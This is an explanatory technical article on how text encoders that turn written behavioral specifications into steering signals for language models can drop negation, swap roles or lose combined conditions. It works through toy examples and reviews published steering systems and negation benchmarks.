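# Negation, Word Order and Combined Conditions in Text Encoders That Specify AI Behavior

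## Text encoders, embeddings and three kinds of misreading

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into one or more vectors, which are lists of numbers. A single vector that represents a whole text is called its embedding. Search engines use embeddings because a computer can compare two vectors far faster than two passages. Some AI systems also use text encoders to specify behavior. A developer writes a behavioral specification, a text that states what an AI system should and should not do, and the encoder turns it into an embedding. A readout, which may be a similarity score, a linear map or a trained network, then uses the embedding to adjust a larger model, called the target model. The target model never receives the text itself.

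The more familiar way to specify a chatbot's behavior is a prompt, which the developer puts at the start of the text that the chatbot processes. The chatbot may still not follow the prompt, but every word of it, including "not", stays available while the chatbot composes an answer. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, built a system that instead uses a sentence encoder to embed a one-sentence description of the desired behavior. The system compares that embedding with the embedded descriptions of 844 control units, applies a learned correction, and passes only the resulting unit settings to a language model with about three billion parameters.

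If two specifications produce exactly the same embedding, the target model must behave the same way under both, however capable it is. A sensitive readout might still distinguish embeddings that are nearly the same, but only measurement can show whether it does.

### One specification, three misreadings

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that follows this specification:

> Explain medicines to patients. Do not recommend doses. Defer to the doctor. Be brief and formal.

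Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something. If an encoder drops the "not" from the second sentence, the readout receives something close to "Recommend doses", the behavior the hospital ruled out.

Binding means keeping track of which role or property belongs to which thing. In "Defer to the doctor", the assistant yields and the doctor decides. An embedding that records an assistant, a doctor and deferring, but not who defers to whom, would equally well describe a doctor deferring to the assistant. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) reports a swap like this. A decoder trained to reconstruct sentences from their embeddings turned "a dentist after examining an ape" into "an ape after examining a dentist".

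The last sentence requires replies to be both brief and formal. If the embedding loses the brevity condition, patients get long, formal letters.

A minimal pair, two texts that differ in one small change that alters the meaning, isolates each error:

| Misreading | Specified | What the embedding may fail to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped | Do not recommend doses. | Recommend doses. |
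| Roles swapped | The assistant defers to the doctor. | The doctor defers to the assistant. |
| Joint condition lost | Be brief and formal. | Be formal. |

The two texts in each row share most or all of their content words. An encoder shows bag-of-words behavior when it responds to which words or concepts a text contains but hardly at all to how they are arranged. Such an encoder will place the two texts close together. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) illustrated this behavior in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* with "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Several models that match images with captions could not reliably tell these sentences apart.

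### From a sentence to a vector

Google's EmbeddingGemma (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of a small modern encoder, with 308 million parameters. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a starting vector. Twenty-four transformer layers then revise each token's vector using all the other tokens, both before and after it. The resulting vectors are contextual, so the one for "recommend" can differ when "not" precedes it.

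The encoder then combines the token vectors into one, a step called pooling. EmbeddingGemma uses mean pooling, which averages the token vectors. Two linear maps then expand the average from 768 numbers to 3,072 and bring it back to 768. A single word and the hospital's whole specification both end up as 768 numbers. Other encoders keep only the vector of a special first token, or take the largest value at each vector position across all tokens. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried all three methods in *Sentence-BERT* and made the average their default.

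The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, regardless of their length. A raw value is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same encoder. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that the E5 family of encoders gave similarities between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated as very dissimilar.

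Text encoders compress each text into a separate embedding mostly to save computation. A network could instead process two texts together and compare them word by word, but Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million comparisons, or roughly 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With separate embeddings, the same search took about five seconds.

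### What contrastive training rewards

Developers shape the embedding space mainly through contrastive training. They collect pairs that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the encoder until each text lies closer to its partner than to the other texts in the same training batch. Write s⁺ for a text's similarity to its partner and sⱼ for its similarity to each candidate in the batch, partner included. Training then reduces

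loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. Once the partner clearly beats the other candidates, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss close to 0.

What the encoder learns therefore depends heavily on the other candidates. If a question about doses has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 to each of three other passages in the batch, on sailing, tax and football, the loss at τ = 0.1 is 0.007. Training has almost nothing left to correct, because recognizing the topic is enough to identify the partner. Adding a copy of the partner with a "not" inserted, at a similarity of 0.78, raises the loss to 0.60. The encoder can then reduce the loss only by separating the denial from the affirmation.

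Ordinary training data seldom contain that extra passage. The first stage of EmbeddingGemma's contrastive training used billions of title-and-body pairs from websites, but no hard negatives (deliberately confusable texts). A smaller second stage included hard negatives, but these are not necessarily denials.

The evidence on this point is clearest for dual encoders, which embed two things separately and compare them using one similarity score. CLIP, the best-known example, does this with images and captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search tests and found that most models lost little accuracy. They attribute this to the datasets, which have few similarly worded captions for a model to tell apart, so ignoring word order is a shortcut that doesn't lower a model's score.

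Negation is also rare in captions, since people describe what a picture shows. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, counted negation words in LAION-400M, a dataset widely used to train public versions of CLIP. These words appeared in 0.70% of captions and made up 0.08% of all words. Some of those captions would not help an encoder learn negation, such as "You will NOT fail with this technique", which was attached to a picture of spare ribs.

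*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that more negated captions would solve the problem. Its model treats each concept as a separate direction. The score of an image against a caption is then a sum over concepts of α × β, where α is how strongly the image shows the concept and β is the weight the caption's embedding gives it. Take the caption "a cat without a dog" and two cat pictures that differ only in whether a dog is present. The picture without the dog scores higher only if β for "dog" is negative. But every picture that correctly matches this caption has no dog in it, so α is zero, and pulling the caption and picture together doesn't push β up or down. Because embeddings have a fixed length, these matches score highest when "dog" has a weight of exactly zero and the whole length goes to other concepts. With that weight, adding a dog to the picture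 doesn't lower its score.

The proof is idealized because it covers only the part of the loss that pulls matched pairs together, and it assumes that an image can show a concept or lack it but never show its opposite. Kim and colleagues argue separately that hard negatives do not solve the problem either. The argument applies only partly to encoders trained on pairs of texts, because a text, unlike a photograph, can describe something as absent.

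### Why opposites lie close together

The difficulty is older than contrastive training. Earlier methods learned word vectors from the contexts in which words occur, relying on the distributional hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. But opposites occur in similar contexts too. For example, a medicine leaflet may contain "take before meals" or "take after meals", with every surrounding word the same. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) listed nearest neighbors in GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. The closest word to "east" was "west", and the neighbors of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

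Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, attribute the same weakness in whole sentences to the same principle. In their example, a strong sentence encoder gave "Global warming is real" a similarity score of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

Some of this closeness is correct. Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, note that "not red" still concerns color, so its vector should stay near the other colors and differ from "red" only in value. Human ratings follow a similar logic, since the standard scale for sentence similarity runs from different topics to full equivalence and, as Cao notes, has no separate level for sentences that deny each other. This is harmless in a search engine, because someone looking for pages about recommending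 doses may well want the page that warns against it, but it is a fault when a readout uses closeness as a measure of agreement.

### A bag of words, worked through

The purest case is an encoder that gives every word one fixed vector and averages them. Here are some invented vectors with three dimensions:

| Word | Vector | Word | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| assistant | (2, 3, 0) | doses | (6, 0, 2) |
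| defers | (1, 2, 3) | do | (0, 1, 0) |
| to | (0, 1, 1) | not | (0, 1, 2) |
| doctor | (5, 2, 0) | suggest | (2, 3, 1) |
| recommend | (2, 4, 0) | amounts | (3, 1, 3) |

The four word vectors in "Assistant defers to doctor" sum to (8, 8, 4), and dividing by four gives an average of (2, 2, 1). "Doctor defers to assistant" contains the same four vectors in a different order, so its average is also (2, 2, 1). Because the two averages are identical, their cosine similarity is exactly 1, and no readout can recover who defers to whom.

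"Recommend doses" averages to (4, 2, 1), and "do not recommend doses" averages to (2, 1.5, 1). The second vector is shorter but points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. The paraphrase "suggest amounts" averages to (2.5, 2, 2), and its similarity to "recommend doses" is only 0.92, so in this example "recommend doses" is closer to its negation than to its paraphrase.

Changing the vector for "not" would not solve the problem. To turn "do not recommend doses" into the exact opposite of "recommend doses", "not" would have to be (−16, −9, −4). But that vector would also push "do not interrupt patients" away from doses, which that sentence doesn't mention. Hermann and colleagues similarly concluded, for a simple additive model, that "not" should have no content of its own and should act as an operation that reverses part of another word's vector. Averaging cannot perform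 such an operation.

The same arithmetic causes problems for combined conditions. If a readout computes one linear score, its score for the average of "brief" and "formal" is the average of its scores for each. Scores of 10 for formality and 0 for brevity give the same result as 5 and 5, so a lot of one condition can make up for the absence of the other.

### How far real encoders resemble it

Some sentence encoders are bags of words by design. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) presents one that averages fixed word vectors without regard to word order. Most current encoders are contextual, and the evidence is mixed on whether they also behave like bags of words.

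Adding word vectors can approximate the embedding of a short phrase well. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested whether adding the vectors of two words predicts the vector of their compound, as with "book", "store" and "bookstore". Across embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. For Mistral's model, the method worked just as well on made-up compounds such as "zoodough". But compound nouns have no roles to swap, so this result doesn't show how well addition works for a full instruction. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that the text encoders of CLIP-type models are also highly additive, closer to older fixed word vectors than to a contextual model such as BERT.

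Word order does have some effect on contextual vectors, even after averaging. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) describes a test that shuffled texts in progressively smaller blocks and compared each result with the original. For averaged contextual vectors from T5, a Google language model, the cosine similarity fell from 0.906 with eight-word blocks to 0.729 with every word shuffled. For T5's vectors before context is added, it stayed near 0.90 throughout, roughly as the toy calculation would predict.

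Negation also changes the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in a dual encoder for images and text, putting "not" before a concept shifted the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Two embeddings of equal length that differ by 31% of that length still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. A readout based on overall similarity would therefore barely detect the shift, but one trained on that particular direction might be able to use it.

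## Finding where an encoder reads the specification

Whether such a small shift matters depends on what lies between the embedding and the target model. Anyone who builds or evaluates one of these systems can start by drawing the path from the developer's sentence to the numbers that enter the target model, and marking the point after which the words themselves are no longer available. The diagram should show which network encodes the text, whether the readout gets a single vector or one for every token, and whether the readout is just a similarity score or a trained network. It should also show any other route the text takes to the target model.

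### Similarity to 844 descriptions

An ordinary chatbot receives its instructions and the user's text through the same input, so the user's text can override the instructions. To separate the two, Castillo and colleagues built MANCELLE-3B, which has a decoder that takes in ordinary text and writes the reply, and a control channel that the decoder can use but cannot change. Each of the channel's 844 control units stands for a feature that a text can have. A unit can be positive (the coming text has the feature), negative (the coming text lacks it) or absent.

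The decoder learned from real text what these settings mean. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, and grouped the useful features into units. Before the decoder predicted a stretch of training text, it received some of the units active in that stretch as positive and some of the inactive ones as negative.

A sentence encoder comes in only when somebody wants to steer the finished model with a description. The steps are:

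1. The encoder turns the description c into an embedding e_c of 768 numbers, and the cosine similarity of e_c to each unit's embedded description gives 844 scores.
2. The system subtracts the median score from every score and rescales the results to lie between −1 and 1. Call this list r(c).
3. It adds a learned correction and squeezes the sum back into the same range:

g(c) = tanh(r(c) + U σ(V e_c))

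4. It blends g(c) with the settings that the decoder predicts for itself from the text so far. At full strength, only the description counts.

In the formula, the matrix V reduces the embedding to 32 numbers, σ is a nonlinear function, and the matrix U maps the 32 results to the 844 units. The two matrices together have about 52,000 trained parameters, very few for a component that translates English into behavior.

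Step 2 is there because the raw similarities ran from about 0 to 0.9, so nearly every unit would otherwise have come out positive. With this step, about half of the units get negative values for any description, because they score below the median. A negative value means only that a unit is less related to the description than a typical unit is, whether or not the description rules it out.

To fit the correction, the researchers needed target settings for each training concept. They measured how active each unit was in texts that express the concept and in texts that don't, and used the difference as the target. On concepts kept out of the fitting, r(c) alone had a cosine similarity of 0.03 to the target, which is almost no relation. The correction raised the similarity to 0.41, which is still a loose match, because even the best-scaled version of a vector with that similarity accounts for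 only about 17% of the target's squared length.

For the concepts in this test, the correction made little difference to the replies. A language model rated how much each reply reflected the intended concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. Unsteered replies averaged about 0.27. Similarity alone raised the average to 1.10, and adding the correction raised it to 1.14. Replies steered with settings computed directly from example texts, without a sentence encoder, averaged 1.31.

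Those concepts came from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and are short descriptions of topics and text features, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". Similarity captures topics best. Some descriptions join two things, like "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures", but the judge gave one score for the whole concept. A reply that dealt only with circuits could have scored well, so the results don't show whether both halves took effect. The main test also measured only steering toward a concept. Castillo and colleagues tried negated descriptions in a separate experiment, discussed below.

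Embeddings also have a less obvious role in this system, because they help form its units. The researchers embedded the descriptions of the autoencoder's features and merged features whose descriptions lay close together. If that step merged two features with opposite meanings, a single unit would represent both, and no later setting could separate them.

### A prohibition traced through the channel

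Suppose the hospital steers this model with "Do not recommend doses". The similarities below are invented, and the example uses seven units instead of 844. It rescales by dividing each distance from the median by the largest distance.

| Unit | Similarity to "Do not recommend doses" | Value in r(c) | Similarity to "Recommend doses" | Value in r(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosages and prescriptions | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
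| Medical advice | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Warnings and prohibitions | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Polite requests | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Football | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Tax law | 0.15 | −0.38 | 0.15 | −0.36 |
| Sailing | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.48 |

The word "not" raises the unit for warnings, but the unit for dosages keeps the highest value because the sentence is still about doses. The units for football, tax law and sailing have negative values, as the hospital never mentioned these topics.

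The system then has to pick which units to send, because the control channel can only mark a unit as positive, absent or negative. Suppose it sends the two units with the highest values as positive and the two with the lowest as negative. Both sentences then produce the same signal, with dosages and medical advice positive and tax law and sailing negative. Although the embeddings and the lists of values differed, the target model receives identical input and will treat the two instructions the same way.

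The correct signal would set dosages to negative, and the channel can carry negative values. Training included something close to a prohibition. At 15% of the boundaries between stretches of text, the researchers replaced the original continuation with one from elsewhere. They then marked units as negative if they had been strongly active in the original continuation but were not in the new one. The decoder was therefore trained on settings that indicate a topic isn't coming even though the context suggests it.

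So far this is a derivation from the formula with made-up numbers, but Castillo and colleagues report a result that agrees with it. They tried to suppress a concept in replies to prompts that normally elicit it. The most effective method was to reverse the signs of the settings that steer toward the concept. When they instead gave the sentence encoder a negated description, the model moved more strongly toward the concept. They attribute this to the encoder picking up features of the original concept despite the negation. The experiment tested concepts rather than rules of conduct like the hospital's, so applying the result to the hospital is a small extrapolation.

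The learned correction could fix this for a single topic. Without a correction, the dosage unit in the example gets tanh(1) = 0.76. A correction of −2 would bring it to tanh(−1) = −0.76, which is what the hospital wants. For this to happen, one of the 32 intermediate numbers would have to respond to "do not recommend doses" but not to "recommend doses", although the two embeddings lie close together. U would also have to link that number to the dosage unit with a large negative weight.

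Doing the same for every topic is much harder. For any description, the term U σ(V e_c) is a mixture of the same 32 patterns over the units. Reversing a negated description requires a correction of −2r(c), and r(c) can vary in hundreds of independent ways, depending on what the sentence is about. A correction of rank 32 could therefore reverse some topics but not all of them. It would also have to learn the reversal from training, and the researchers did not train it on suppression.

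### One embedding that sets the weights

Many systems have no labeled units and use the embedding to change the target model's weights directly. They do this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights or a change to them. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin et al., 2025) trained a hypernetwork to adapt a language model to a task using only a description of it.

The changes take the form of a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

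W′ = W + AB

If A has r columns and B has r rows, with r as small as 8, the adapter needs far fewer numbers than W. Training an adapter normally takes many examples of the task, but Text-to-LoRA generates an adapter in a single pass.

According to *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary of the work, a ready-made encoder called gte-large-en-v1.5 turns the description into an embedding. The hypernetwork takes this embedding, together with learned vectors that identify a layer and a type of weight matrix, and outputs the adapter for that position. The readout is therefore a trained network, but it receives the description only as a single vector. Charakorn and colleagues trained it either to reproduce existing adapters or by rewarding it directly when the adapted model gave the right answers. The second method worked better on new tasks. It also lets errors in the final answers shape the readout,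 although they can't restore information that the encoder has dropped.

To check that the descriptions matter, Charakorn and colleagues compared descriptions aligned with the task against unaligned ones, and the unaligned ones gave lower benchmark scores. This shows that the hypernetwork uses the embedding, but not that the embedding captures how the words are arranged. A description of the wrong task usually has the wrong words in it too, so an encoder that ignored word order and every "not" could pass this test.

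Benchmark scores are also a weak check because a system like Text-to-LoRA could misread descriptions badly and still score well. *Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reran Text-to-LoRA on ten benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science and coding. Text-to-LoRA raised the language model's average score from 55.8 to 66.4. A single ordinary adapter, trained on all the training tasks at once and given no description, reached 65.4, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement was available without reading a description.

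Zhyper itself is closer to behavioral specification, since Abdalla and colleagues also used it to make a model answer in line with the norms and values of a culture. It shares A and B across all descriptions and lets the hypernetwork choose only a short list of numbers z for each weight matrix:

W′ = W + A diag(z) B

Here diag(z) is a matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each number in z scales one component of the adapter, and a negative number reverses that component's effect. The researchers preferred a version with eight numbers. Like the control channel in MANCELLE-3B, this readout can express "the opposite of this", but only if negating a description changes its embedding enough to change the hypernetwork's output.

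*HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to editing text and code. A frozen sentence encoder encodes the editing instruction and the original passage together as one vector, from which a trained network generates part of an adapter. Because the vector also represents the whole passage, a "not" in a ten-word instruction probably influences it less than if the instruction were encoded alone. However, the language model also receives the instruction as ordinary text, so it still has the original wording if the embedding misrepresents it.

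### Readouts that receive every token

A readout doesn't have to work from a single embedding. It can take the separate vector of each token and learn which ones to use. The difference grows with the length of the text. The hospital's specification has 16 words, so in a plain average "not" contributes one sixteenth of the result, or about 6%. With attention, the weight of each token is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

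where sᵢ is a learned score for how relevant token i is. If "not" has a score of 5 and the other 15 words have scores of 0, "not" gets 91% of the weight.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) turns a description into a steering vector, which the system adds to the target model's internal activations while the model processes a user's request. The encoder is a copy of the target model with the later layers removed. It processes the whole description, and the last token's vector can carry information from all the earlier tokens. A small network then converts that vector into the steering vector. The description still has to fit into one vector, but the researchers trained the encoder together with this network. The encoder could therefore have learned to preserve a "not" if losing it had increased the loss on the training data.

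They scored the replies from 0 to 2, combining how well a reply followed the description, how well it answered the user and how fluent it was. On descriptions new to the system, with a two-billion-parameter target model, HyperSteer scored 0.373 when its encoder received only the description. The score rose to 0.608 when the encoder also received the target model's activations on the user's request. Putting the description in the prompt instead scored 0.762.

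In a smaller test with ten concepts, Sun and colleagues varied the encoder's depth. Going from 2 layers to 20 raised the score on new descriptions from 0.549 to 0.623, but the score on familiar ones only from 0.707 to 0.733. A plausible explanation is that an encoder can partly memorize familiar descriptions but has to work out a new one from its words.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, kept all the token vectors. Their system, FLAS, encodes the description with the target model's own first two layers, which stay frozen. A trained block then uses attention to compare the target model's activations with every token of the description, and moves the activations in small steps:

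hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here hₖ is the activation after k steps, v is the learned direction of movement, N is the number of steps (three in the main experiments) and T sets the overall strength. On the same benchmark and the same two-billion-parameter model, FLAS scored 1.015 on new descriptions, compared with 0.762 for the prompt. With a nine-billion-parameter model, FLAS scored only slightly higher than the prompt, 1.113 against 1.091. When the researchers disabled the attention to the description, the score on the smaller model fell to 0.109.

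In FLAS, the token "not" has its own vector, which the readout can access. Whether the readout uses that vector well depends on training. Both systems learned from about 16,000 AxBench concepts, taken from the labels of autoencoder features, and from example replies that express each concept. These examples train a readout to introduce a topic, but do little to train it to treat "not" as a signal to leave the topic out.

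FLAS has one feature that might help by accident. During training, Jin and colleagues penalized the system when two different concepts in the same batch moved the activations in similar directions. If a batch contained both a description and its negation, the penalty would push their directions apart, but it wouldn't necessarily make those directions correct.

### When the target model encodes the text

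Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, criticize Text-to-LoRA for generating an adapter from a single state of the entire text, which they call a severe bottleneck. They use the target model itself as the encoder. SHINE adds a series of learned memory tokens to the end of the text and runs everything through the target model, with some extra trained weights. It collects the vectors of the memory tokens from every layer, and a small transformer converts them into a LoRA adapter. The number of memory tokens is

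M = ⌈rD/H⌉

where r is the rank of the adapter, D is the sum of the input and output sizes of all the weight matrices in one layer, and H is the length of each vector. With this choice, the memory holds at least as many numbers as the adapter, so the text doesn't have to pass through anything narrower than the adapter itself.

The target model in SHINE processes the specification with its full ability to understand language, but in a separate pass. When it later answers a user, it has the adapter but no longer has the text. Even if the model understood "do not recommend doses" in the first pass, an error in the conversion to weights could produce an adapter that encourages recommending doses.

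That conversion can lose details. In *Parametric Skills*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used the same architecture to turn written procedures for AI agents into adapters. They tested whether a model with the adapter could reproduce the procedure, and found that SHINE's general training did not preserve the content faithfully enough. They added training that gave extra weight to code, procedural steps and behavioral instructions, because such details may take up only a small part of a document and so contribute little to an ordinary loss. The models then reproduced the procedures more faithfully, including those critical parts. A single "not" takes up even less of a document than an instruction does, so it may also need extra weight in training.

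*Parametric Skills* also shows why it is useful to check a system's implementation. Its formal description has a frozen text encoder that turns each procedure into one vector, as in Text-to-LoRA, but the implementation follows SHINE. Someone who traced the path from the equation would therefore put the bottleneck in the wrong place.

| System | What encodes the text | What the readout receives | Type of readout | Does the answering model also get the text? |
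|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, similarity only (Castillo and colleagues) | Separate sentence encoder | One vector | Bare similarity | No |
| MANCELLE-3B with correction | Separate sentence encoder | One vector | Similarity plus a small trained part | No |
| Text-to-LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues) | Separate frozen encoder | One vector | Trained | No |
| Zhyper (Abdalla and colleagues) | Separate text encoder | One vector | Trained | No |
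| HyperEdit (Zeng and colleagues) | Separate frozen encoder | One vector for instruction and passage | Trained | Yes |
| HyperSteer (Sun and colleagues) | Trained copy of the target model's earlier layers | The last token's vector | Trained | No |
| FLAS (Jin and colleagues) | The target model's first two layers, frozen | Every token's vector | Trained | No |
| SHINE (Liu and colleagues) | The target model with extra weights | Many memory vectors from all layers | Trained | Only in the separate encoding pass |

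### Why the target model cannot repair the error

It is tempting to think that a sufficiently capable target model would notice that something had gone wrong. It can't when two specifications share an embedding, and information theory extends the point to signals that lose only part of a specification. Let S be the specification, Z the signal that the readout sends, X the user's text and Y the reply. If S can affect Y only through Z, then

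I(Y; S | X) ≤ I(Z; S | X)

where I(Y; S | X) measures how much the reply reveals about the specification to someone who already knows the user's text. The reply can't reflect more of the specification than the signal contained.

A capable model might still guess from a patient's questions that it is working for a hospital, and that hospitals generally don't want chatbots to recommend doses. But if the signal is identical when the specification says "recommend doses", as it might for a tool that helps pharmacists, the model would make the same guess. Any guess that suits one of these customers then fails the other.

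Sending the text to the target model by a second route, as HyperEdit does, makes the missing information available again. The adapter and the text then conflict, and only testing can show which one the model follows. The second route is also worth checking, because it may not carry the original words. For comparison with MANCELLE-3B, Castillo and colleagues trained a conventional language model to follow a list of labels in its prompt, each with a level from 0 to 10. The model could read its whole prompt, but an encoder had helped choose the labels, which belonged to the four control units whose descriptions were closest to the requested concept by cosine similarity. The hospital's prohibition might reach such a model as "dosages: 10", and the model would follow that label correctly even though it omits the prohibition.

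The user could also try to correct the assistant. If it starts recommending doses, a nurse could type "please don't suggest doses". This would often work with an ordinary prompted chatbot, because later text can override earlier instructions. MANCELLE-3B's steering, however, largely held up against text written to undo it. Besides the replaced continuations, the researchers trained it on about 361,000 conversations in which the reply followed a theme unrelated to the user's request, so the decoder learned to follow the control channel even when the text conflicted with it.

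Nothing in the control channel shows whether a setting was intended or mistaken. The model has learned to resist text that contradicts its settings, so if the dosage unit is positive because the sentence encoder lost a "not", the model would probably resist the nurse's request. This is an inference from the training method, and a polite correction might work better than an attack, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. The more strongly a control channel resists users' text, the more important it is that the encoder reads the specification correctly.

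The channel does make the settings easy to check before the model talks to anyone. Every unit in MANCELLE-3B has a description, so a developer can list the settings and see that the one for dosages is positive. The numbers in an adapter have no descriptions. In the comparison by Abdalla and colleagues, an ordinary rank-8 adapter contained about 3.4 million numbers, and nobody could spot a missing "not" by looking through them.

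## Checking negation: what encoders do with "not", "no" and "without"

A lost "not" is easier to look for in the encoder's output, before the readout. Most published tests of negation come from search, where a system ranks passages, pictures or recordings by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. Their results therefore apply most directly to readouts that rely on similarity, such as the one in MANCELLE-3B.

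### Why an encoder can score below chance

NevIR, a widely used test for text search, consists of pairs of passages that are identical except for a key negation. Each pair has two queries, one for each passage. A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right passage first for both queries, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it passes. Random guessing gets each query right half the time, so it passes 25% of the pairs.

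Many encoders score far below 25%. To see how, suppose that one passage describes an assistant that recommends doses and the other describes an assistant that does not. The similarities here are invented:

| Query | Similarity to the affirming passage | Similarity to the denying passage |
|---|---|---|
| Which assistant recommends doses? | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Which assistant does not recommend doses? | 0.88 | 0.87 |

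The encoder ranks the affirming passage first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong, and fails the pair. An encoder that hardly responds to "not" always fails, because it ranks the passages in the same order both times and the two queries require opposite orders. Random ranking would sometimes get both queries right.

The encoder in this example does react to the negation, which cuts the affirming passage's lead from 0.04 to 0.01. Let b be the average of the two leads, which measures the encoder's preference for one passage whatever the query, and let s be half the difference between them, which measures the effect of the negation. The leads are then b + s and b − s, and the encoder passes only if

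s > |b|

In the example, s is 0.015 and b is 0.025. The negation has an effect in the right direction, but it is too small to change the order.

Figures in *Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) show this pattern in a real system. The paper uses NevIR to test a search system that takes 70% of its score from a Qwen3 embedding and the rest from two methods closer to keyword matching. The system ranked the right passage higher for 52.30% of queries, which is close to chance, but got both queries right in only 10.79% of pairs. These two figures imply that it got exactly one query right in about 83% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

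### Which networks pass

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original experiments and added newer models. Their test set had 1,380 pairs.

| Type of model | How it compares query and passage | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words, weighted by rarity | 2.0% |
| Dual encoders | One vector for each text | DPR 6.5%, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 22.6%, GritLM-7B 39.0% |
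| Late interaction | One vector for each token, matched by a fixed rule | ColBERTv2 12.8%, ColBERTv1 19.8% |
| Cross-encoders | Process both texts together | From 24.9% to 65.2% |
| Language models as rerankers | Read the query and both passages in a prompt | Mistral-7B 46.3%, GPT-4o 70.1%, o3-mini 77.3% |
| People | | 100% |

Every dual encoder except GritLM-7B scored below chance. GritLM's result shows that a single vector can hold more information about negation than most encoders put into it. Size alone doesn't explain its lead, because a version of Promptriever built on the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model scored only 19.7%. Van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that GritLM's additional training in generating text may have helped, but they did not test this.

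The ColBERT results are relevant to whether keeping every token's vector would solve the problem. ColBERT keeps these vectors, finds the most similar passage token for each query token, and combines the similarities into one score. "Not" contributes only its own best match to this score and can't reverse the contribution of "recommend". A readout with trained attention, such as the one in FLAS, doesn't have this restriction.

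Cross-encoders and language models did much better on the same passages. The best cross-encoder, from Jina, has only 278 million parameters. Bian and colleagues found a similar gap when they reordered the top 20 results of their search system. A cross-encoder raised pairwise accuracy from 10.79% to 43.36%, and the language model Qwen3-14B raised it to 58.99%. A cross-encoder needs both texts at once, so a system that has to produce an embedding from the specification alone can't use one for that. But a developer could use a cross-encoder to check the embedding.

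Language models have improved a great deal since o3-mini came out in early 2025, so 77.3% is not their current limit. The human score of 100% probably overstates how reliable the test's official answers are. When Bian and colleagues had people review 76 of the queries, the reviewers had no preference between the passages in 19 cases and left four unresolved. Of the 52 clear preferences that could be compared with the official answers, five disagreed. Errors at that rate would lower a good model's score somewhat, but they can't explain a score of 6.5%.

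The newest encoders in these two studies date from 2025. Scores for encoders released in 2026 would be useful, because GritLM's result is a reason not to assume they all fail.

### Exclusions and double negatives

A rule can also exclude something by making an exception. ExcluIR tests this with queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Each of its 3,452 manually annotated queries comes with two passages, and the model has to rank the right one first. Each item has only one query, so random guessing scores 50%.

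Van den Elsen and colleagues found that only cross-encoders and language-model rerankers did reasonably well on both NevIR and ExcluIR. They also trained one model of each neural type on one test and evaluated it on the other, where only the cross-encoder improved. An encoder that handles "Do not recommend doses" may therefore still misread "Discuss anything besides doses", so a developer whose rules include both forms has to test both.

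SemAntoNeg combines negation with opposites. An encoder receives a sentence and three candidates, and has to place the sentence closest to its true paraphrase. For "The dose is safe", the true paraphrase could be "The dose is not dangerous" and the other two candidates could be "The dose is not safe" and "The dose is dangerous". Here "The dose is not safe" shares more words with the original than the true paraphrase does.

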